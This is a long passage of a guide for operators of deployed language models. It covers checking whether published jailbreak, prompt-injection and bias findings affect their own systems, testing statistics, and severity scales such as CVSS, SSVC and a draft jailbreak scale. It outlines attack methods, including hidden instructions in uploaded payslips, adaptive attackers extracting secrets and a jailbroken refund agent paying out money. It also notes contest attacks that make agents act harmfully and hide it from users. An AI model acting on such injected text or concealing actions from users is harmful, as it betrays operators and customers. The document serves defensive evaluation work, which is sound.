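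Tests with the same name can differ. HarmBench is a set of 400 harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime and misinformation. Its creators applied 16 attack methods to the requests. A Stanford University leaderboard sends each request directly and uses a different classifier to judge the replies, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* explains. A model that refuses direct requests but complies with the attack versions would look safe on the leaderboard and unsafe on the original test.

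The system prompt can differ too. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *SimpleSafetyTests*, the same leaderboard runs another test, SimpleSafetyTests, without a system prompt, although the original version used system prompts. Most operators write their own, so neither version matches what their customers use.

Trackers also treat safeguards differently. Artificial Analysis tests hosted models through the developer's own service but runs open-weight models locally, without separate safety classifiers. This makes sense for studying attackers, who can download an open-weight model and leave the classifiers out, but it underestimates how well protected an operator is when it runs the same model behind a good classifier. According to Kahn, every model has its safeguards on in the public contests that supply Gray Swan's attacks.

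Testers have to decide how to score a request that a provider's filter blocks before the model sees it. Scale Labs, whose FORTRESS benchmark is the basis for one part of the Safety Index, gives a blocked harmful request a harm score of zero and does not count a blocked harmless request as a refusal. A provider with an overcautious filter would therefore do well on both measures, even though the filter blocked ordinary questions from the operator's customers.

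A tester who reads only an agent's final message can miss actions the agent took earlier. 凤凰网科技 reports that in 29.5% of cases in Arena's test, the model had used a tool before it refused.

An operator should therefore choose the test that best matches its risk instead of averaging the rankings. Customers cannot chat with the bank's letter-writing model, so its resistance to weapons jailbreaks matters little. Prompt injection matters much more, because applicants upload payslips that the model might read.

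### Old and little-used versions

The delay between a model's release and the first research on it varies widely. FAR.AI tested the latest public versions from four companies in the week of 29 June 2026 and three newer models in the week of 13 July, and published the results on 29 July. The sentiment model had been available for more than two years before anyone publicised its country bias. The paper on loan letters appeared months after the bank approved the model studied in it. These individual cases don't establish a typical delay, but they suggest that researchers test prominent models for well-known dangers much sooner than they find subtle bias in an ordinary task.

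Researchers then turn to newer models. Timm and colleagues plan to update the leaderboard with each major release, but those updates may not cover the version an operator has pinned. A good result for a new version does not apply to an old one. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack in July 2026, but FAR.AI had found critical weaknesses in GPT-5's safeguards a year earlier. A company that still runs GPT-5 needs to know whether OpenAI's fixes reached that version.

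Even prominent models may not have undergone safety tests that already exist. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) cite a review that counted 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018. As of March 2024, developers and researchers were using only 12 of them on leading models. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues also describe a UK government report on five language models that did not name the models, so no operator could match the results to its own version.

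The supply of testers is also limited. Kahn reports that fewer people are able and willing to attack the leading models than in 2024, because agents take more technical skill to test than chatbots did. Some of these testers choose their targets for the prize money, and sponsors have little reason to offer prizes for attacks on a version they are about to retire.

If the bank's search finds nothing about claude-sonnet-4-6, the reader should record "no tests found", with the date and the search terms. The reader should record "no flaws found" only if somebody has tested for the flaw in question, and the entry should name that test. FAR.AI did not include claude-sonnet-4-6 among the seven models it tested, and FAR.AI's tests would not have detected bias in loan letters.

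The number of published findings is a poor measure of a model's safety. A popular model may have 50 known flaws because hundreds of researchers have examined it, while an obscure model may have none because nobody has looked. The obscure model may also attract fewer attackers, which is an advantage, but jailbreaks often work on several models, and an attacker can try a published jailbreak on any model. The operator of the popular model at least knows which flaws to test for.

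If researchers have rarely studied a version, its operator can still use research on related models, such as the base model of a fine-tuned version. For a hosted model, the operator can look at the versions released just before and after it, and assume that a flaw found in both is probably in the pinned version too until a test shows otherwise. The operator can also ask the provider which safety tests it has run on that exact version and when it last ran them. If the provider has no recent results, the operator will have to run the tests itself.

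## How can an operator check whether a finding applies to its own system?

To check a finding, an operator confirms the model version, works out whether anyone could reach the flaw through its application, tries to reproduce the problem in a test copy, and records the answer with reasons. The first two steps may answer the question within an hour. Reproduction takes longer and is easier to get wrong, because a few failed attacks are only weak evidence that the system is unaffected.

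*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated, LLM-powered attacker that revised its prompt injections over hundreds of rounds based on the target's responses. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all leaked the three secrets the researchers had embedded, even with their default safety settings active, though Claude took longer than the other two. This finding passes the first step because the bank runs claude-sonnet-4-6.

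### When researchers tested a different version

Many findings concern models the operator doesn't run, so the operator needs to know how often an attack on one model also works on another. Three studies measured this for prompt injection.

Three studies tested whether attacks that succeed against one AI model also succeed against others. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used attacks from a public contest in which 464 participants tried to make AI agents take a harmful action and hide it from the user. Of about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, 8,648 succeeded. The researchers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on those 13 models and two others. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) ran the same 630 tests on each of six models and counted how often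 an injection that succeeded against one model also succeeded against another. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) replayed attacks from an earlier contest, unchanged, on models that were not in that contest.

| Study | Attacks from | Tried on | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues | All 13 models | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% |
| Dziemian and colleagues | All 13 models | Gemini 3 Pro | 16% |
| Dziemian and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | Each of the other models | 44% to 81% |
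| Dziemian and colleagues | Qwen3 VL 235B | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% |
| Korgul and colleagues | GPT-5 | The other models, on average | 82.5% |
| Korgul and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | The other models, on average | 39.1% |
| *LLMail-Inject* | Earlier contest | GPT-5 mini | 47% |
| *LLMail-Inject* | Earlier contest | GPT-5 with high reasoning | 22% |

Attacks usually transfer from well-defended models to weaker ones, but often fail in the other direction. An operator should therefore take a finding more seriously if the researchers tested a model at least as robust as its own. The range for Claude Opus 4.5 is less certain than the others because only 44 attacks in the set had succeeded against it.

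A newer version may resist many old attacks, as the two Gemini results suggest. The comparison probably overstates Gemini 3 Pro's resistance, though, because some of the attacks were designed for Gemini 2.5 Pro and none for Gemini 3 Pro. A model that resists one set of attacks may also be vulnerable to another. At most 0.2% of attacks on existing agent benchmarks had succeeded against GPT-5, according to *LLMail-Inject*, compared with 22% of the contest's attacks. Models from the same provider also tend to share weaknesses, as *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports for Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

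How the provider made the new version may also matter. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, using 150 small models that had all received the same safety training. Some came from the same run of pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from general text. Others came from separate runs on the same data or from runs on different data. Every model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times.

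The researchers called a prompt reliable if the model failed to refuse it at least nine times in ten. A prompt that was reliable on one model was also reliable on another 75.0% of the time if the two shared a pretraining run, 60.9% if they shared only the data, and 58.7% if they shared neither. A jailbreak is therefore more likely to keep working on a new version if the provider has only trained an existing base model further than if it has pretrained a new one. Operators seldom know which the provider did, and commercial models are far larger than the ones in this study.

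Most of these rates are too high for an operator to dismiss a finding just because the version differs. The exception is the 0% rate when attacks on a weak model were tried on the most robust model in the contest. The rates also vary too much for an operator to assume its own version fails as often as the version in the paper.

### Whether anyone can reach the flaw

A flaw in the model matters to an operator only if the operator's application exposes it. To check this, the operator should trace who can write the text that the model reads, what else the model can see, what it can do with its tools, and who receives its output. The operator should examine the running system, because someone may have connected a new data source since the last design document was written.

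To check whether its system could leak secrets, the bank would first look at its prompt. If the prompt holds only instructions about tone and the applicant's own record, it contains no secrets for an applicant to extract. The bank would need to check more than the prompt if the model can also search other customers' files. Even if there are no secrets to leak, the same method might work for another purpose, such as using an uploaded payslip to alter a letter.

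Attackers in a study often have advantages that real attackers lack. In the contest run by Dziemian and colleagues, participants could see the conversation before writing an attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. An applicant to the bank sees only a finished letter, perhaps days later. This makes an attack harder, but an attacker could submit many applications or learn about the system from a former employee.

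A paper may also report several flaws, each of which needs a separate check. For example, a bank that withholds applicants' sex and age from the model has removed one cause of the disparities in the loan-letter study, but certain values in a record can still trigger false statements.

### Reproducing the finding in a test copy

A test copy should have the same model version, system prompt, settings, tools and filters as the live system, but with invented customers and a dummy database so that a successful attack changes no real records. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) criticises current practice for testing models alone and neglecting how a flaw appears in the larger system. The larger system can block an attack that works on the model alone, or give a harmless-looking output serious consequences.

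The tester should first try the published example as written, then adapt it to the operator's task. Korgul and colleagues found that mentioning details of the agent's task in an attack raised its success rate by up to nearly six times. An attack written for a shopping website may therefore fail at the bank only because it does not mention loans.

If the attack fails on the bank's system, the tester also needs to know whether the test can detect the flaw at all. One way to find out is to run the attack in a setup where it should succeed, such as the researchers' original configuration. If it fails there too, the provider may have blocked it, or the tester may have copied it wrongly.

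The operator needs to define what counts as a successful attack before testing starts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports an attack that appeared to succeed 100% of the time when the check looked only for refusal phrases, but 50% of the time when another model assessed the answers. The bank could count the payslip attack as successful whenever the hidden text changes any statement in the letter.

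One failed attack is weak evidence that a finding doesn't apply, because a model can respond differently to the same input each time. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed. The tester should repeat each attack, perhaps 20 times, and record how often it works.

### What a run of clean tests proves

Suppose the bank tries 300 different payslip attacks and none of them changes the letter. If each attack succeeded independently with the same probability p, the chance of 300 failures would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The usual upper limit for p is the value that makes this chance 5%.

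After n clean trials, the 95% upper limit on the success rate p is the solution to (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 300 clean trials, the bank can be 95% confident that the success rate is below 1%, but not that it is zero. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the limit as 0.57% after 520 clean trials and 0.14% after 2,100.

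An attack that succeeds only 1% of the time can still be dangerous if attackers can keep trying. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. At 3% per attempt, it would be about 95%. The bank's 300 clean tests therefore don't rule out a flaw that a persistent attacker would probably find.

These formulas also assume that the trials are independent, random samples of the attacks the bank will face. Running one prompt 300 times breaks that assumption, because it measures how often that prompt succeeds and gives almost no information about a differently worded one. Slight variations on one template are not much better, because if one fails, the others probably will too.

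Kaur suggests a rough correction for tests that come in groups of m similar prompts. The tester divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ measures how alike the results within a group are. ρ is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. With groups of 25 and a ρ of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 300 tests count as about 88 independent ones. The upper limit then rises from 1% to about 3.4%.

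Attackers who adapt cause a more serious problem because they learn from each failure and look for whatever the tester missed. Their next attempt is therefore not a random draw from the tester's list. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed attacks with attacks that changed in response to results. Some defences that had low failure rates against the fixed attacks failed up to 50% of the time against the adaptive ones.

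Kaur therefore counts a whole adaptive campaign as one trial, even if the attacker sends a hundred prompts. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. The strongest result came from a filter in the application's code, which checked each response before delivery and allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. The rule of three would put its leak rate below 0.02%, but that is too optimistic because the attacks built on one another and so were not 15,000 separate trials. The result is still encouraging, partly because such a filter does not depend on the model resisting the attack.

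The bank should therefore do both kinds of test. Running a varied set of fixed attacks gives it a number to compare with later results, while having a skilled person spend two days trying to break the system gives it a better idea of what a determined attacker could do.

### Testing for bias

Tests for bias need the same care about samples, but they compare groups instead of counting successful attacks. To see whether disclosing age changes the letters, the bank could use matched inputs, producing two letters from each of 1,000 records and changing only the age. Someone who does not know which age the model received would then check whether each letter explains all the main reasons for the refusal.

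Suppose that for 960 of 1,000 records, the two letters in the pair are both complete or both incomplete. In 30 of the remaining pairs, only the letter to the older applicant leaves out a reason, and in the other 10, only the letter to the younger applicant does. If age made no difference, the model's randomness should split those 40 pairs roughly evenly. A split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur by chance only about 0.2% of the time. The estimated effect is 20 more incomplete letters per 1,000 for older applicants, or two percentage points.

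The other cause of false statements in the loan-letter study was input values that were more common in some groups. Matched inputs can miss this cause, so the bank also has to compare letters based on typical records from each group. It should include the groups in the paper and groups among its own customers, such as people who write in another language. Cattell and colleagues point out that an independent auditor can pass a model that later proves biased against a group nobody examined.

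Before testing, the bank should decide how large a difference would matter. If 10,000 letters a year go to older applicants, a difference of two percentage points means 200 more people with an incomplete explanation. A very large test could detect a difference of a few letters a year, which might not justify changing the system.

The number of cases depends on that choice. For two separate groups with failure rates p₁ and p₂, the approximate number needed in each is:

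n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm.

| Failure rates to distinguish | Letters needed per group |
|---|---|
| 20% and 10% | About 200 |
| 10% and 5% | About 430 |
| 1% and 0.5% | About 4,670 |

Kaur gives the last figure for a similar task, detecting whether a model's rate of harmful answers has halved. Matched pairs often need fewer records because the two letters in each pair differ only in the characteristic being tested.

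A large test may still include too few cases from a small group to reveal a problem in that group. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains, for side effects of medicines, that the rule of three applies to each group separately. If 300 letters contain no false statements but only 30 went to applicants over 70, the rate for those applicants could still be about 10%. Testing many groups also makes a false alarm more likely. With 20 independent comparisons and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64%, so the bank should repeat any surprising result on fresh records.

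### When reproduction is unsafe or unlawful

Operators should not reproduce some findings. Generating sexual images of children can be a crime even when done to test a safeguard. A successful weapons jailbreak would put dangerous instructions in the operator's logs. Tests that use real customers' records may breach privacy law, and attacking someone else's system may break computer misuse law. Majumdar and colleagues note that harmful material can also harm testers psychologically.

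When an operator tests a copy of a hosted application, the attacks still reach the provider's live service. The provider's terms may forbid this, or its systems may flag the tests as a real attack and suspend the account. The operator should read the terms and get written permission if needed. Laws differ between countries, so the operator should also take legal advice before any test that might produce illegal material or reach other people's systems.

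An operator can often test for a vulnerability using a harmless goal instead of a dangerous one. To test the payslips, the bank could hide an instruction in one to add a meaningless word to the letter. If the word appears, an applicant can influence the letter. This test doesn't require the bank to produce a fraudulent letter. For a malicious model file, the operator can compare hashes and check the version of the loading software without opening the file.

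For other findings, someone with the right expertise and authority can run the test. Dziemian and colleagues withhold most of their attacks but offer to run the full set on request. If the provider reports no successful attacks on the operator's exact version, the operator should ask how many independent trials it ran, how many responses it took per prompt, and whether the same test had detected a known flaw in a model. Few published reports give even the number of independent trials. Kaur reviewed nine public documents on leading models and found only one result reported with exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials.

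If neither a safe test nor good outside evidence exists, the operator can still rule out some flaws from its application's design. For example, it can rule out illegal image generation if the application cannot produce images. If the design does not rule out a flaw, the operator should leave the question open or assume that the flaw applies.

### Recording the answer

Software suppliers already have a standard way, called Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX), to record whether a vulnerability affects a product. If a product contains a vulnerable library but never uses the faulty part, the supplier can say so in a VEX statement, which saves customers from investigating. *Minimum Requirements for Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2023), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, sets out four statuses: "affected", "not affected", "fixed" and "under investigation". An "affected"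 statement must include an action, and a "not affected" statement must give a reason.

The format suits AI flaws better than a CVE scan does, because whoever writes a statement can create an identifier for a flaw that has none and can identify the product by a file hash or commit. Anyone can write a statement, so the bank does not have to wait for Anthropic. If there is no statement about a flaw, the product may still be affected.

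CISA offers five standard reasons for "not affected". They concern software, but each has a rough equivalent for models.

| Standard reason | Equivalent for a model |
|---|---|
| The component is not present | The operator does not use the affected model |
| The vulnerable code is not present | The pinned version predates the update that introduced the flaw |
| The product never runs the vulnerable code | The flaw is in image reading, and the application sends only text |
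| An attacker cannot control the vulnerable code | Only trained staff write the model's inputs |
| Protections already prevent exploitation | Code outside the model removes the dangerous input every time |

CISA's *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2022) reserves the last reason for protections that users cannot disable and that "completely prevent exploitation" by known methods. A classifier that stops 95% of jailbreaks does not qualify, so the correct status is "affected", with the classifier listed as a partial protection. The reasons do not account for attacks that combine several vulnerabilities. For example, an input that only staff can write is no longer safe if an attacker gets into a staff account.

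Bias does not fit these reasons well, because it can cause harm without an attacker. The bank can instead give a written explanation, which VEX allows. SecurityWeek's *Meet AIVEX, a New Triage Model* describes a proposed extension with fields for a model's origin and the stage at which a flaw arises, but in mid-2026 the group responsible for the underlying format was still considering it.

After its checks, the bank's records might look like this:

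| Finding | Status | Reason and next step |
|---|---|---|
| The model leaks secrets | Not affected | The prompt holds no secrets and the model cannot search other files. Check again if either changes |
| Hidden text in a payslip alters the letter | Affected | None of 300 prepared attacks worked, but a specialist succeeded by adapting them. Remove hidden text before the model reads a payslip |
| The model explains less to some groups when it knows their age | Affected | Matched letters differed by two percentage points. Remove age from the prompt and test again |
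| Certain values in a record trigger false statements | Under investigation | The first test had too few cases. Ana Silva will report on a larger one by 15 January |

Each record also needs the date, the exact version and a link to the test results. An open investigation needs a named person and a deadline, or it may stay open until the model is retired.

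## How is the severity of a flaw judged?

The severity of a flaw depends partly on the flaw itself and partly on how an operator uses the model. Outsiders can publish a score for the flaw, but they seldom know what the operator's application can access or whom it affects, so the operator has to judge that part.

### What CVSS measures

Most security teams start with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. Vulnerability records usually show the base score, which combines the difficulty of an attack with the damage it could do. An attack is easier if it works over the internet, needs no login and doesn't depend on a victim clicking anything. The damage depends on whether an attacker could read data (confidentiality), change it (integrity) or stop the system from working (availability).

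Log4Shell, a vulnerability in the Java logging tool Log4j, rated as severe on all of these. An attacker could run code on a server by getting it to log a crafted line of text. The US standards agency NIST gave it the maximum score of 10 (Beraud, 2024).

A CVSS base score does not show whether anyone is exploiting the vulnerability or whether a particular company's system is exposed. A vulnerability that scores 10 on a machine with no network connection may be less urgent than one that scores 6 on a website under attack. CVSS has extra metrics for threats and for the user's environment, but many organisations use only the base score. The security newsletter article *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (Resilient Cyber, 2026) cites research which found that choosing what to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random.

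The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given CVE in the next 30 days. According to Resilient Cyber, organisations that prioritise by EPSS can cover the same risk with an eighth of the work of a CVSS-based strategy.

Both sources depend on CVE identifiers, which most jailbreaks and biases lack. For those flaws, an operator has to look for signs of exploitation in incident databases, news reports and its own logs.

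### Deciding how fast to act

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which the CERT Coordination Center introduced in 2019, produces a decision instead of a number. In the version for organisations that run software, the user answers four questions:

1. Exploitation: has anyone published a working attack, or are attackers already using one?
2. Exposure: can anyone on the internet reach the system, or only a few people?
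3. Automation: could an attacker automate the attack and repeat it on many targets?
4. Human impact: how badly could it affect people's safety or the organisation's essential work?

A decision tree converts each set of answers into one of four results. "Defer" means doing nothing for now, "scheduled" means acting during regular maintenance, "out-of-cycle" means acting sooner than that, and "immediate" means acting as fast as possible. Two companies can reach different decisions about the same vulnerability because their exposure differs. Resilient Cyber reports that CISA's directive BOD 26-04 replaced CVSS with SSVC as the basis for US federal agencies' deadlines. An operator can also use SSVC for a jailbreak, since none of its questions requires a CVE identifier.

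Ranking findings matters more as reports multiply. AI tools now find software vulnerabilities faster than people can check them, and some participants in the CVE Program's July 2026 forum said reports had increased tenfold or more. Many reports were duplicates or false alarms. Obviously worthless reports were becoming rarer, but participants still received long, polished reports of vulnerabilities that did not exist.

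Jerry Gamblin of the security company Empirical Security told the forum that the growing number of published CVEs is no reason to panic, because only a small fraction ever need urgent action. Ray Carney of Tenable, another security company, pointed out that a CVE record shows that a vulnerability exists but not whether an organisation should fix it first. To decide that, the organisation also needs to know who is exploiting the vulnerability and whether they can reach its systems.

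Chris Nims of the bank Capital One would spend less time ranking flaws. Engineers can take longer to determine whether a vulnerability is exploitable than to fix it, and about 80% of the AI-written fixes that Nims discussed needed no human changes. This approach suits software that a company can patch itself. The bank with the loan letters cannot patch claude-sonnet-4-6 and must test every new filter or prompt before using it, so it still needs to decide which findings justify that work.

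AI can help rank flaws if people use it carefully. Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA warned the forum that AI-assisted reports can exaggerate severity, especially when someone just asks a model for a score. Models may do better when they assess each CVSS attribute separately against defined criteria. If the bank uses an LLM to sort the findings from its research watch, it should ask separate questions about exposure, exploitation and harm, and have a person check the answers.

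### Scales for jailbreaks

On 30 June 2026, when the US government lifted export controls on Fable 5, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* announced work on a shared scale for jailbreak severity. Anthropic then published an early draft, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which has four criteria.

| Criterion | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Public tools or weaker models can do the same | Expert-level output, or much faster work for experts |
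| Breadth | How many attack tasks it works on | One vulnerability | Many targets and types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn the known technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | Already public |

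Anthropic adds the four scores and converts the total into one of five levels: CJS-0 (none, or informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). It intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, even if it is easy to find and use.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes Anthropic's examples for both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4, while a jailbreak that produces an SQL injection example like those in common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

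Anthropic may raise the calculated level but cannot lower it. It may raise the level if no fix is likely soon, or if the jailbreak becomes much worse in combination with other known flaws. It may also do so if the jailbreak has already produced something dangerous, such as details of an unknown critical vulnerability in widely used software.

A jailbreak's severity rating can change even if the model does not. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell. In December 2021, assuming no other tool could find it, the capability gain would be large. Today the gain would be zero because every scanner detects it. Discoverability can also raise a rating, since a confidential jailbreak becomes easier to obtain once somebody posts it online. An operator of a pinned version should therefore date each rating and review it when a technique becomes public.

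In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own CVSS-style scale. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026). These roughly match Anthropic's first three criteria. The main difference appears to be that Ferreira's list has no separate item for discoverability. A scale without one would rate a secret jailbreak the same before and after publication, which is simpler but less useful for deciding how quickly to act.

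The bug bounty programme 0DIN already had a different measure, the Jailbreak Evaluation Framework, which scores a model's output from 0 to 100 for how much prohibited content it contains. The framework then combines such scores into a rating from 0 to 10 (Thal, 2026, *JEF Framework Expansion*). The categories of prohibited content include illicit drugs, chemical and biological threats, and copyright violations. A model that accurately repeated a dangerous recipe from a public website could score highly on this framework, although its capability gain on Anthropic's criteria would be small.

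OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common security risks in web applications, is developing a broader AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). It covers data poisoning, model manipulation and misaligned agents as well as jailbreaks, and focuses first on the risks of AI agents. Resilient Cyber reported in mid-2026 that AIVSS was at version 0.8 and that its developers had integrated SSVC's decision-tree method. The article's author, a founding member of the AIVSS project, considers it the most natural place for a jailbreak scale because of its existing scope and its members' standing. The author also argues that any such scale must account for what a jailbroken model can access and do in a particular deployment.

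### One jailbreak in two deployments

Suppose someone posts a short jailbreak prompt on a public forum. In three out of ten attempts, pasting it into a chat makes one version of an LLM ignore its restrictions, including its operator's rules, for the rest of the conversation. The jailbroken model will write scam emails and simple attack code, but so will several free models.

The furniture shop runs this version in two places. A public chatbot answers questions about sofas and has no tools and no access to customer records. A refund agent also chats with customers and can send payments of up to $200 without human approval.

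| Part of the rating | Public chatbot | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | None, because free models write the same things | Same |
| Breadth | Works on many kinds of request | Same |
| Ease of weaponization | Paste the text and retry a few times | Same |
| Discoverability | Already public | Same |
| Level on Anthropic's scale | CJS-0 | CJS-0 |
| What the model can do | Write text | Send the shop's money |
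| Likely harm | Embarrassing screenshots | Theft |
| Chance of undoing it | Good, since the shop can correct or disown the text | Poor, once the thief has withdrawn the money |
| Probable SSVC decision | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle, or immediate once thefts begin |

The CJS-0 rating suits Anthropic's purpose of judging how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do. But an attacker who jailbreaks the refund agent gains access to the shop's money, which no other model can provide. Anthropic did not design its scale for this kind of harm, and its cyber classifiers also exclude fraud and general financial crime. A shop that read only "CJS-0: informational" could leave the refund agent open to theft.

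If an attacker makes 100 attempts overnight and 30 succeed, the shop loses $6,000. Capping total refunds at $1,000 a night would limit the loss, so the shop could lower its rating for the refund agent even though the jailbreak works as well as before. It should raise its rating for the chatbot if somebody later connects the chatbot to customers' orders. The shop therefore needs to record the assumptions behind each rating, such as "no tools" or "$1,000 nightly limit", so staff know when to reconsider it.

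### Objections to the scales

One objection is that developers rate jailbreaks of their own products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that a finding that one developer rates as most severe might hardly interest another, and that developers have a reason to understate severity because they like to advertise how well their models withstand outside testing. Even FAR.AI, an established tester, finds that developers dispute its severity ratings.

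Publishing the criteria helps, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave support Anthropic's scale for that reason. The rule against lowering a calculated level also helps, but the developer still chooses the scores that go into the calculation. The capability gain score is especially open to dispute, because the rater has to decide which other tools count as widely available. Anthropic relied on such a comparison in June, when it found in its own tests that weaker models could reproduce the behaviour that had alarmed the US government. The result may well be right, but it would have been more convincing from an independent tester.

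Barton-Cooper and Gleave want researchers to be able to appeal to an independent expert. If a developer overruled the expert, its leadership would have to approve the decision, and the company would include it in published statistics. In the longer term, they want an outside organisation to rate severity. The Frontier Model Forum would not be independent, since its members are AI developers.

Another objection is that severity scores look more precise than they are. According to the CVSS 4.0 user guide, in a copy posted by CISO2CISO (2023), the designers sorted about 15 million possible combinations of answers into 270 groups. Experts ranked the groups from least to most severe and decided where "high" should end and "critical" begin. The designers then fitted the groups in each band to the scores available there, such as 9.0 to 10.0 for critical. A score of 8.8 therefore reflects how experts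 ranked a group of vulnerabilities, and does not mean that a vulnerability is twice as dangerous as one with a score of 4.4.

Anthropic uses five levels instead of decimal scores, but the level still comes from adding points for different things. A point for being easy to find counts as much as a point for helping an attacker do more damage, and nobody has shown that the two are equivalent. Raters can also disagree about what the terms mean. Anthropic calls a jailbreak universal if it unblocks "a wide range of cyber capabilities", while FAR.AI requires success on 75% of its test requests in one area. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that Anthropic and its partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are working on a standard definition.

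Rough severity levels are still useful if people treat them as rough. An operator mainly needs to know whether to act today, this month or at the next review, and a coarse scale is enough to decide that. If the operator records the answer to each question as well as the final level, a colleague can see where they disagree.

The scales' focus on cyberattacks is harder to work around. Anthropic treats techniques that reveal a model's system prompt as out of scope and publishes its own prompts. That is reasonable for Anthropic, but an operator that has put a password in its prompt should rate the same technique as serious. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call for similar scales for other catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons. Capability gain would probably apply to those risks too, because the concern is still what an attacker could newly do, but it does not apply to discrimination, which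 needs no attacker.

### Rating ethical harm

A biased model can be completely secure by CVSS's standards, because it reveals no data, lets nobody alter data, and keeps running. The harm comes from ordinary use, so the difficulty of an attack is irrelevant. An operator needs to ask how many people the flaw affects, how badly it affects each person, whether the harm is reversible, and whether the flaw interferes with a legal right.

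The United Nations' 2011 Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights take a similar approach. They define the severity of an impact by its scale (how grave it is), its scope (how many people it affects) and how far it can be remedied. If a company cannot deal with everything at once, it should start with the most severe impacts and those that would become impossible to remedy if it waited.

The table applies these questions to three invented cases. In the first, the bank finds that its model more often leaves reasons out of letters to older applicants than letters to other applicants. The other two use the sentiment model with the country bias.

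| Question | Loan letters | Sorting film reviews | Screening tenants' references |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many people? | About 200 more a year get incomplete letters | Thousands of reviewers | A few dozen applicants a year |
| How bad for each? | They may miss grounds for an appeal | The site files a review under the wrong heading | They may lose a home |
| Can anyone undo it? | Yes, if corrected letters arrive in time to appeal | Yes, by sorting the reviews again | Rarely, once somebody else has moved in |
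| Is a legal right involved? | Probably, equal treatment in lending | Probably not | Probably, equal treatment in housing |
| Rating | High | Low | Critical |

The film site affects the most people and has the lowest rating. The operator would be safer borrowing Anthropic's idea of a minimum level and rating a flaw at least "high" whenever credible evidence suggests that it interferes with a legal right. If the operator instead multiplied the number of people by a harm score, enough misfiled reviews would outrank a family losing a home. With a minimum level, the number of people can raise the rating but not lower it.

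A strict minimum could produce too many "high" ratings if it also covered trivial differences between groups. The threshold that the bank sets before a test reduces this problem, but a lawyer should approve it, since a difference that the bank considers small may still be illegal.

The number of people affected is often uncertain at first. If a check of 30 letters to applicants over 70 finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 10%. If the bank sends 1,000 such letters a year, as many as 100 people could receive a false statement. The bank should use that upper figure in its rating while it runs a larger test, especially if the time to appeal is short.

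Reversibility also depends on whether people know that something has gone wrong. A customer whose money disappears will usually complain, but an applicant who receives a plausible letter with a reason missing has nothing to compare it with. The bank may get no complaints even if the flaw affects many people, so a lack of complaints is not a reason for staff to lower the rating.

The bank also has the conflict of interest that critics see in AI developers, because it is rating harm done by its own product. A high rating would create extra work for the team that runs the letter system, so somebody outside that team should approve the rating. That person should also hear from older applicants or an organisation that represents them, because they may know of consequences the bank has missed.

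## What can an operator do about a flaw in a model it cannot repair?

A software bug usually sits in particular lines of code, which the developer can rewrite and send out as a patch without changing the rest of the program. A model's behaviour, however, comes from billions of weights acting together, and the weights that lead it to leave a reason out of one letter also help it write all the others. To change that behaviour, the provider has to train the model further, which can also alter answers unrelated to the flaw. This produces a new version, so operators have to repeat their tests.

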